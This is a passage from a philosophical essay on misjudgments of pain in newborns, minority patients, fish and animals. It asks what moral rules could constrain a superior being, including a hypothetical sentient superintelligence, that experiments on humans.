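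Patients' own reports haven't always corrected misjudgments of their pain. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* cites a study of emergency rooms in which Black patients with broken limbs were less likely to get painkillers than white patients who reported similar pain. Describing pain in detail may make no difference to a listener who has already decided how much people like the patient can feel.

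### Fish, crabs and octopuses

The debate over newborns was partly about whether their brains had the parts needed to feel pain. Key (2016), in *Why fish do not feel pain*, makes a similar argument about fish, whose brains really do lack some of the parts that humans use. He points out that vertebrates tend to use the same structure for the same job, such as a particular structure at the front of the brain for smell. Because human pain depends on the cortex and fish have no comparable structure, he concludes that they can't feel pain.

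Elwood (2016), in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, answers that many animals see well with eyes and nervous systems completely different from ours, so a different brain might feel pain too. A superior being might find that pain in its own kind depends on an organ that humans lack, and conclude, as Key does about fish, that we feel no pain. We could then reply, as Elwood does, that pain might not require the same organ in every creature.

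The behavioural evidence is also in dispute. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues injected bee venom or acetic acid into the lips of rainbow trout. The trout breathed faster, rocked from side to side and took much longer to start feeding again than trout injected with salt water. The trout injected with acid also rubbed their lips on the gravel. Morphine reduced the rocking and rubbing, which would be surprising if the trout were only clearing an irritation from their mouths.

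Sceptics reply that fish behave almost normally after surgeons open them up to implant transmitters, and that they reacted little to hooks and acid in other experiments. Key (2016), in *Going beyond just-so stories*, accuses his critics of mistaking an escape response for consciousness because they see animals in human terms. By contrast, Mather (2016), in *An invertebrate perspective on pain*, argues that animals from several very different groups plainly share the experience of pain.

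Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises all vertebrates, including fish, as sentient, along with octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and their relatives. It requires a committee to consider how government policies affect these animals' welfare. The government added the invertebrates after Jonathan Birch and his colleagues reviewed more than 300 scientific studies. In 2025 Cynthia Schuck-Paim and her colleagues estimated that a trout left to suffocate in air endures about ten minutes of moderate to intense pain. Their method assumes that trout feel pain, which Key denies.

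Everyone agrees that fish have no human-like cortex, but they disagree about whether a different structure can serve the same function. Closer anatomical study may therefore not settle this dispute, unlike the one about newborns. Brown (2016) says in *Fish pain* that denying fish feel pain has huge consequences because it affects billions of fish. People who catch, sell and eat fish therefore have a strong interest in the answer, but that doesn't show that Key is wrong.

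### Mistakes in the other direction

People have also attributed pain, or something like it, to things that probably felt none. In 1966 Cleve Backster, an American polygraph expert, connected a lie detector to a houseplant and became convinced that the plant reacted when he thought about burning a leaf. He later reported that plants reacted when brine shrimp died nearby. Scientists repeated the shrimp experiment with better controls and found no such reaction.

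Observers can misjudge babies' pain too. Duff and colleagues mention that some babies get high pain scores during a mere nappy change. Scientific American's *The Mystery of How Babies Experience Pain* describes recordings in which a tap set off a burst of brain activity in premature babies much like the one that followed a heel prick. Observers can also underestimate pain. According to Goksan and colleagues, a sugar solution can lower a baby's pain score without reducing the brain's response to the injury, so a nurse might mistake a quiet baby for a comfortable one.

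Some of Hoffman's trainees rated Black patients' pain higher than white patients', although the patients in the study were alike apart from race. These trainees may also have been overcorrecting for a prejudice they knew about.

Overestimating pain can do harm. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates*, a 2026 study, notes that more than 40% of extremely premature babies now get fentanyl, the drug that Anand had to argue for. In the only large trial of continuous fentanyl for babies on ventilators, the drug reduced the pain of medical procedures over the first three days, but not the prolonged pain of being on a ventilator. Babies who got it were also more likely to still be on a ventilator after a week. This shows that the doctors of the 1980s had reason to worry about side effects, though it isn't a clear case of overestimating pain,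 since these babies may well have been in pain.

Sometimes we don't know whether we are overlooking pain or seeing it where there is none. Surgeons in the United States perform about 1,500 operations a year on fetuses, according to *Fetal Pain*, and must decide whether to give them painkillers. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists says that a fetus cannot feel pain until after at least 24 to 25 weeks. Other researchers think it can feel pain earlier. Both sides know how the argument about newborns ended, but they can't determine from it when a fetus begins to feel pain.

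### How much the record proves

The famous cases in which the strong denied the pain of the weak are famous because the denials were wrong, so they don't show that such denials are always wrong. Nobody writes histories of the times when people rightly said that a carrot or a corpse felt nothing. An anaesthetist who tells a worried student that the patient can't feel the knife, although the patient's heart is racing, is also denying that a helpless person is in pain, and is nearly always right.

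So the record doesn't give us the error rate we needed to decide how far to defer to the judge. For that, it would have to include every creature that could feel and show how often experts denied it. Another reason the list of errors is lopsided is that somebody suffers when people wrongly deny pain, and the victims or their defenders may eventually prove the mistake. Hardly anyone is worse off if people wrongly attribute pain to a plant, so that mistake may never be investigated.

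This objection doesn't apply to rulings about whole groups of people who could speak for themselves. Masters and physicians ruled that several such groups felt less pain than they themselves did, and none of these rulings has turned out to be right. These cases weren't selected for containing errors, because they include every such ruling that we can check by listening to the people concerned. Humans as a whole can also speak for themselves, so they belong to the same class. But the sample is small, and the people in it had the same sort of nervous system as those who judged them. A judge from another planet could say that we should have expected humans to be alike, and that this tells us nothing about how humans compare with it.

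### Would a better-informed judge make our mistakes?

Some of our errors came from ignorance of the body. A judge that knew every physical fact would not think that Black people had thicker skin, or that a nerve without myelin couldn't carry a pain signal. If all our mistakes had been of this kind, they would be no reason to doubt the judge, just as the mistakes of medieval astronomers are no reason to doubt modern ones. But a judge that had learned about us mainly from our writing might share even these errors. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) warn that language models encode racial and ethnic biases and may perpetuate race-based medicine.

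Other errors came from drawing the wrong conclusion from a fact, and knowing more facts doesn't always correct them. Some doctors knew that a newborn's reactions could be reflexes, and concluded that newborns felt no pain. Followers of Descartes such as Malebranche thought they could explain a dog's whimper mechanically, and so saw no need to suppose that the dog was in pain. A superior being that could trace every scream through the nerves to the throat could explain everything a human does in this way, and might be even more tempted than Malebranche to think that the explanation left nothing out. To avoid his mistake, it would have to notice that it had the same kind of explanation for its own screams.

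Self-interest and status are harder to dismiss as sources of error. Slave owners had a lot to lose by admitting how much enslaved people felt, and the bias that Trawalter and colleagues found seems to depend on how people see another person's rank. Greater knowledge protects somewhat against these biases, because it leaves fewer gaps to fill with convenient guesses. But some of the best-informed doctors in the world denied that newborns feel pain, which supports Wasserman's worry that a cleverer being might simply produce better excuses.

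The record is also much more relevant to a judge's claim that we feel little or no pain than to its other possible claims, because nearly all these rulings were about whether others felt pain, or how much. A judge that admitted our agony and said only that it did not matter could fairly object that it was not making the same mistake.

The anaesthetists of 1988 are perhaps the closest parallel to that judge, since most of them accepted that newborns felt pain and still hesitated to treat it. Their reason was that the drugs were dangerous, and they never said that the pain was unimportant. Anand and his colleagues tested that reason by giving some babies stronger anaesthesia and counting the complications. If the judge gives a similar reason for refusing to lift the press, we can ask to see the evidence, but no trial could test the bare claim that pain like ours doesn't count.

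## What rules could hold between very different minds

Suppose a painful disease is spreading among the judge's kind. The judge can find a cure by infecting a hundred humans, who will be in agony for a month and then recover. The judge doesn't dislike humans. It wants to use them because, like the monkeys and pigs that human scientists use, they are similar enough to be informative and can't stop it.

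We may never be able to prove to the judge that pain like ours counts. But people who disagree about the foundations of morality often follow the same rules, so a rule might cover the judge, the humans and a pig.

A rule could help the humans in two ways, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall illustrates in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007) with a man who is standing on your foot. You could get the man to see that you are in pain and that this is bad. A whimper, which a pig can also make, might be enough, and anyone else who could move the foot would have the same reason to do it. Or you could demand that he move, which a pig can't do. He can accept the demand as a reason only if he accepts your authority to make it, and then he must also accept that you have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is.

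### Equal weight for equal suffering

If equal suffering matters equally, as Singer holds, a month of agony counts the same in a judge, a human or a pig. This principle still allows the experiment if the cure would spare a thousand judges a month of the same agony and there is no gentler way to find it, because the experiment would then prevent far more suffering than it causes. The experiment would be wrong if the cure spared only fifty judges. The judge would also have to consider infecting a hundred judges instead of the humans, since the judges would suffer no more and would probably be better subjects.

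It is hard to know whether two beings suffer equally. *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* (Fischer and Sebo, 2023) discusses how to compare the welfare of beings made of different materials, such as humans and AI systems that might one day have feelings. It starts with a doctor who has two human patients, one with a severed artery and one with a papercut. The doctor can ask both to rate their pain from 1 to 10, or ask how much they would pay to reduce it. These methods are imperfect even among humans, and they don't work with a dog.

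Beings may also differ in how good or bad they can feel. Fischer and Sebo call this a being's welfare range, the span from its worst possible state to its best. In their illustration, an elephant's range is −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's is −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it could be (−0.09) is therefore worse off than an ant that is 50% as badly off as it could be (−0.0045).

Suppose the judge gives its own kind a range of −1 to 1 and humans a range of −0.1 to 0.1. A human who is 80% as badly off as possible scores −0.08. A judge with a bad cold, who is 10% as badly off as possible, scores −0.1, so the cold counts as worse than the human's agony. But if the human range is half as wide as the judge's, the human scores −0.4 and is four times as badly off as the judge. If we told the judge that our pain was 10 out of 10, it would learn where we were on our own range but not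 how wide that range was, so it still couldn't compare our pain with its own.

To estimate a range, researchers need an observable measure that correlates with the intensity of feeling. Fischer and Sebo mention the amount of information a being can process, though they don't endorse it. Any such measure assumes that the feelings of the beings being compared have broadly similar structures, functions and origins. This assumption is more plausible for humans and pigs, which share much of their anatomy and evolutionary history, than for humans and a being made of silicon. Feelings in different materials might even be of different types that are impossible to compare in principle. Philosophers also disagree about whether welfare consists of feelings or of something else, such as getting what one wants.

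Fischer and Sebo still think the project is worth attempting. Some experts once thought we couldn't compare welfare between two humans, and others thought we couldn't compare it between species, but researchers have found rough methods for comparing humans and are developing them for comparing species. Rough methods are often good enough, such as when you can save either an elephant or an ant from a burning house.

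They also recommend checking whether a mistake in the estimates would change the decision. In the example of the cold it would, because widening the human range reverses the answer. A judge acting in good faith should then look for an action that is right on either estimate, such as giving the humans painkillers if these wouldn't spoil the results, rather than choose the figure that suits it.

Equal weight gives the judge a reason it could recognise without accepting that we have any authority over it. It is running the experiment to stop judges from suffering, so it already treats some suffering as a reason to act. If it replied that it cares only about the suffering of its own kind, it would have to explain why the same agony matters in one body and not in another.

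### Rules for beings that can answer each other

Darwall thinks our moral obligations are what members of the moral community have the authority to demand of us. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) traces this authority to Kant's idea of a free and rational agent. When I make a demand of you, I assume that we are both such agents and that this alone lets each of us make claims on the other.

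If the judge and the humans are both such agents, the humans can demand that it not experiment on them without their consent, even if the experiment would do more good than harm. Darwall gives the example of interfering with one person's choices in a way so shocking that somebody else gives up a plan to do the same to a third person. It would still be wrong to interfere. Similarly, the judge couldn't justify using a hundred humans on the grounds that it would shame another judge out of using another hundred.

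This protects us only if we qualify as agents who can make demands, and Speaking of Research argues that we would. It imagines visitors called the Gorgons, who see our greatest cities as we see ant mounds and debate whether to do harmful experiments on us. The article proposes that all moral agents in the universe are equals. In the comments, the philosopher Robert C. Jones objected that this treats moral agency like a minimum height, which everyone tall enough meets equally. He thinks the abilities behind moral agency, such as empathy and control over one's own behaviour, come in degrees. The Gorgons might then be "super" moral agents who saw us as only the beginnings of moral agents.

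The author answered that something can come in degrees and still have a limit, as temperature does at absolute zero. The author couldn't see how anyone who understands morality and fully controls their actions could do better. That may be right, but few humans fully control their actions, so most of us would fall below the limit. We would need a lower threshold, like Buchanan's, to count as the Gorgons' equals. Even then, they might decide that what we do isn't really reasoning, as Sparrow fears.

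Darwall's example of parents and children suggests what we would lose if we didn't qualify. Parents can overrule a small child who refuses healthy food, as long as they take account of how unpleasant the child will find it. If they insisted that their middle-aged daughter eat her broccoli, they would be failing to respect her, even if it would do her good. A judge that saw us as small children would still have to care about our pain, but it wouldn't have to ask our permission.

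Rules that hold only between rational beings would not cover a pig. In a passage Levine quotes in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, Kant says that a man who shoots a dog too old to work does not fail in his duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge". Kant thinks the man damages his own humanity instead. Theories that base morality on a contract tend to leave animals out too. The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)* describe a hypothetical contract that rational agents make, at first out of self-interest, to govern how they treat one another. It then seems obvious that only rational agents will have moral standing.

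The pig's pain can still matter. T. M. Scanlon has a theory of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his theory, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. But Parfit quotes him as saying that we have reason to prevent and relieve the pain of animals, and that failing to respond to this reason is a moral fault. The pig's protection then depends on a reason that doesn't come from any agreement.

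In *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, Birch (2019) says that Kantians have "struggled terribly" to include animals among the beings we can have obligations to, and calls Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* a bold attempt to do so. Korsgaard also has to explain why people with severe dementia don't lose their standing when they can no longer reason. In *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, she answers that such a person is still the same kind of being, one who should function rationally but can't. This helps people with dementia only if the superior being judging them already accepts that humans in general can reason.

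Accountability gives us a strong ground for complaint, but it gives the judge a reason only if the judge accepts our authority to make demands. Darwall thinks we can't establish that authority by arguing about what would make the world better, so we can't show that the judge owes us an explanation just by showing that something hurts us. He describes someone who scrupulously avoids stepping on people's feet but denies that anyone has a right to demand it. A judge like this would leave us alone, but if it changed its mind, it wouldn't think we had any right to object.

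The judge would find it harder to deny our authority if it gave us orders. If it commanded the hundred humans to report to the laboratory and blamed those who stayed at home, it would be treating them as agents who can recognise and act on a legitimate demand. If Darwall is right, it would then have to accept that they can make demands of their own. It could avoid this by catching them without saying anything, as people catch monkeys.

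### Precaution when nobody is sure

A judge that doubts whether humans feel anything could follow a rule designed for such doubts. Birch proposes one in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which begins with the case of Kate Bainbridge. When she was 26, inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and never told her about her feeding tube. Once she could communicate again, she reported that having her mouth suctioned had frightened and hurt her so much that she tried to hold her breath to escape it.

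Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is sufficient for designing precautions. He counts all adult vertebrates, including humans and pigs. He thinks precautions should depend on signs of sentience, not intelligence, so under that rule a superior being couldn't use our lower intelligence as a reason to ignore us.

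A superior being also can't rely on its own opinion that we feel nothing. Birch says that people who boil crabs alive are negligent if they haven't looked at the evidence that crabs may be sentient, and reckless if they know this is a realistic possibility but refuse to take proportionate steps. Birch (2025) adds in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* that decision-makers have repeatedly neglected serious risks because they were too confident that a being wasn't sentient.

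But the rule forbids only gratuitous suffering. Birch wants utilitarians, Kantians and followers of all the major religions to be able to accept it, so it has to be undemanding. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the people responsible don't take proportionate precautions. Many people think gaining medical knowledge is a good enough reason to cause suffering. The judge could therefore go ahead if it used anaesthetics where possible and no more humans than it needed, which is roughly what many countries require of scientists who experiment on animals.

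Because people disagree about which precautions are proportionate, Birch suggests that panels of at least 150 ordinary citizens should decide. After hearing from experts, they would apply four tests to each proposed precaution:

- Is it compatible with the society's shared values?
- Does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or as far as possible?
- Does it avoid imposing more harm or cost than is reasonably necessary?
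- Is it consistent with how the society treats other risks?

The citizens of the judge's society would be judges, and they might reject a ban on the experiment because the ban would leave sick judges without a cure. The third test requires that they could justify the burden of protecting us to those who would bear it, but none of the tests requires that anyone could justify the experiment to us. Birch would let a panel add members to speak for beings that can't take part, such as animals, but he thinks the panel itself must make that decision.

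Birch says that a justification doesn't really justify anything to the people affected if they can't understand it. He is discussing the burdens of precautions, but we could ask the judges to meet the same standard by explaining the experiment in terms we could follow. Humans who asked for this could not meet that standard in their own experiments on pigs, because a pig can't follow any explanation.

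If the judge cares about suffering and admits that it might be wrong about who suffers, it could recognise a reason to take precautions. We could then complain if it was careless. But if the judge is sure that we suffer and thinks our suffering is unimportant, a rule about uncertain sentience doesn't help us.

### Treating the weak as you hope the strong will treat you

Humans usually have some reason to be decent to each other because others can return the favour. We have nothing to offer a superior being and can't punish it. But it might one day meet something as far above it as it is above us.

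In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a sentient artificial superintelligence might judge humanity, and compares its arrival to that of alien ships whose crews have seen all our broadcasts. Van Belle describes eight principles that such a mind might hold. One is "recurprocity" (from "recursive" and "reciprocity"). A being that follows this rule treats weaker beings roughly as it hopes a stronger one will treat it. If a superintelligence treats humans well, it may hope that its own successor will treat it well too.

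Van Belle offers these principles as conjectures with no empirical support and rates confidence in each, calling the ratings subjective and tentative. Confidence is "high" for recurprocity, for a precautionary principle like Birch's, and for a "gradualist" principle that superior beings will put their own needs before ours. It is only "low" for the idea that more sentient beings will be more moral. If superior beings followed both recurprocity and the gradualist principle, the judge would give us less than it gives its own kind but more than nothing, and would expect the same from anything above it.

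To apply the rule, the judge would ask whether it would want a stronger being to infect it with a painful disease for medical research. If not, it should leave the humans alone, and humans should treat pigs with the same restraint. The pig benefits even though it can't follow the rule. But a judge that would willingly suffer for a stronger being's research could continue the experiment.

The stronger being also might not return the judge's kindness. It might if it had been watching, or if it followed the same rule because it feared something stronger still. But suppose everyone knows which being is the strongest there will ever be. Nothing stronger can reward that being, so the rule gives it no reason to be kind to the second strongest. The second strongest knows this, so it can't expect a reward for being kind to the judge, and the judge can't expect one for being kind to us. The rule therefore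 works only if each being thinks there might be a stronger one.

Van Belle calls recurprocity a special case of the Golden Rule, the rule that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us. Sidgwick noted in *Methods of Ethics* that this rule is imprecise, since someone might want help in doing wrong and be willing to help in return. Two individuals, A and B, may also have such different natures that it would be wrong for A to treat B as B may rightly treat A. The judge could therefore say that its nature entitles it to better treatment than us, but it should expect a stronger being to claim better treatment than the judge for the same reason.

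Recurprocity gives a judge that worries about its own future an easily recognisable reason to follow the rule, even if it cares nothing for us. But this reason isn't about our pain, and it gives us no grounds for complaint. If the judge breaks the rule only because it is willing to take the risk, it has been reckless with its own future but hasn't broken any promise to us.

### If the judge is wrong about us, are we wrong about pigs?

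People have long used superior aliens to argue about how we treat animals. Fosl (2007) discusses a question credited to the philosopher Richard Rorty. If vastly more intelligent aliens wanted to eat us, what could we say to them that wouldn't also apply to our eating beef? In *The Allegory of the Alien Invasion* (Kretz, 2015), aliens now eat humans, and one human complains that the aliens don't understand or value moral behaviour, then admits that humans didn't either when they were in charge.

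For the judge, the argument goes like this:

- The judge is wrong to dismiss our pain, because we suffer.
- Pigs suffer too.
- So we are wrong to dismiss the pain of pigs.

The evidence that pigs suffer is strong, so anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion needs another reason why the judge is wrong. John Harris asked whether superior beings from another planet would have the right to treat us as we treat the animals we keep and kill for food. *Moral Vegetarianism Part 10 of 13* (KBJ, 2009) reports a critic called Martin's reply that most humans are persons, as the aliens presumably are, while most animals probably aren't. If being a person gives someone a right to life, it could be wrong for the aliens to eat us but permissible for us to eat pigs.

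But Martin assumed that we caused the animals no pain. His reply doesn't apply to a painful experiment unless only a person's pain matters, and in that case a newborn baby's pain wouldn't matter either. We could say that persons have extra protection against being used in experiments, as Darwall's view suggests. But that would be a reason to treat humans better than pigs, not to ignore the pigs' pain.

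In *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights*, the writer Rhys Southan, a former vegan, calls the comparison with aliens "something of a cheat" because it puts us in the animals' place but lets us keep our human minds. He says people in a slaughterhouse would feel a horror and existential anguish that cows and pigs don't, though he accepts that animals suffer and want to live.

Southan is right that the comparison can exaggerate how much animals suffer. We shouldn't imagine that a pig in the experiment would lie awake thinking about death, but it would still feel the pain of the disease. The pig may also be worse off in one way, since nobody can tell it that the pain will stop after a month. The judge could also use Southan's point against us, by saying that humans don't feel the deeper anguish that judges would feel in our laboratory.

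Southan also argues that we can't consistently apply the Golden Rule to animals. He imagines vegan aliens who would eat us only if they needed meat for their health, but who treat us as vegans treat wild animals. They take all our crops, knock down our cities to build their own, poison us when we try to get our food back, and keep a few of us as neutered pets. Even farming that produces only plants does similar things to animals. To stop, we would have to give up agriculture and civilisation, and even then other animals would gain nothing from having us around. He concludes that any sacrifice short of human extinction is a "token" compromise.

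This shows that a ban on using animals would leave out much of the harm we do to them, and that nobody could follow a rule against harming them at all. But driving always carries some risk of hitting a pedestrian, and we still have to brake when we see one. Southan says that ending factory farming and animal testing would be excellent news for the animals involved, so it is odd to call this a token gesture. The consistency argument requires only that we stop dismissing the pain of pigs. It doesn't imply that we must never cause them pain, or that every experiment on them is wrong.

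A different weakness is that finding an inconsistency doesn't settle which belief to give up. KBJ points out that we can't consistently hold all three of these beliefs: that it is wrong for superior aliens to eat us, that it isn't wrong for us to eat animals, and that no relevant difference would justify us in eating animals without also justifying the aliens in eating us. Harris gives up the second and Martin the third. KBJ asks whether anyone gives up the first. Someone who was more certain that pigs' pain doesn't matter than that our own does could give it up and agree with the judge, though few people in the laboratory would.

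The argument doesn't give the judge a new reason to stop, because our treatment of pigs has no effect on how much the disease hurts us. Someone who eats bacon can still be right that the judge shouldn't infect people, just as a thief can be right that he was robbed. But if the judge asked that person why it should care about a weaker creature's suffering, they would struggle to give a reason they had ever acted on themselves.
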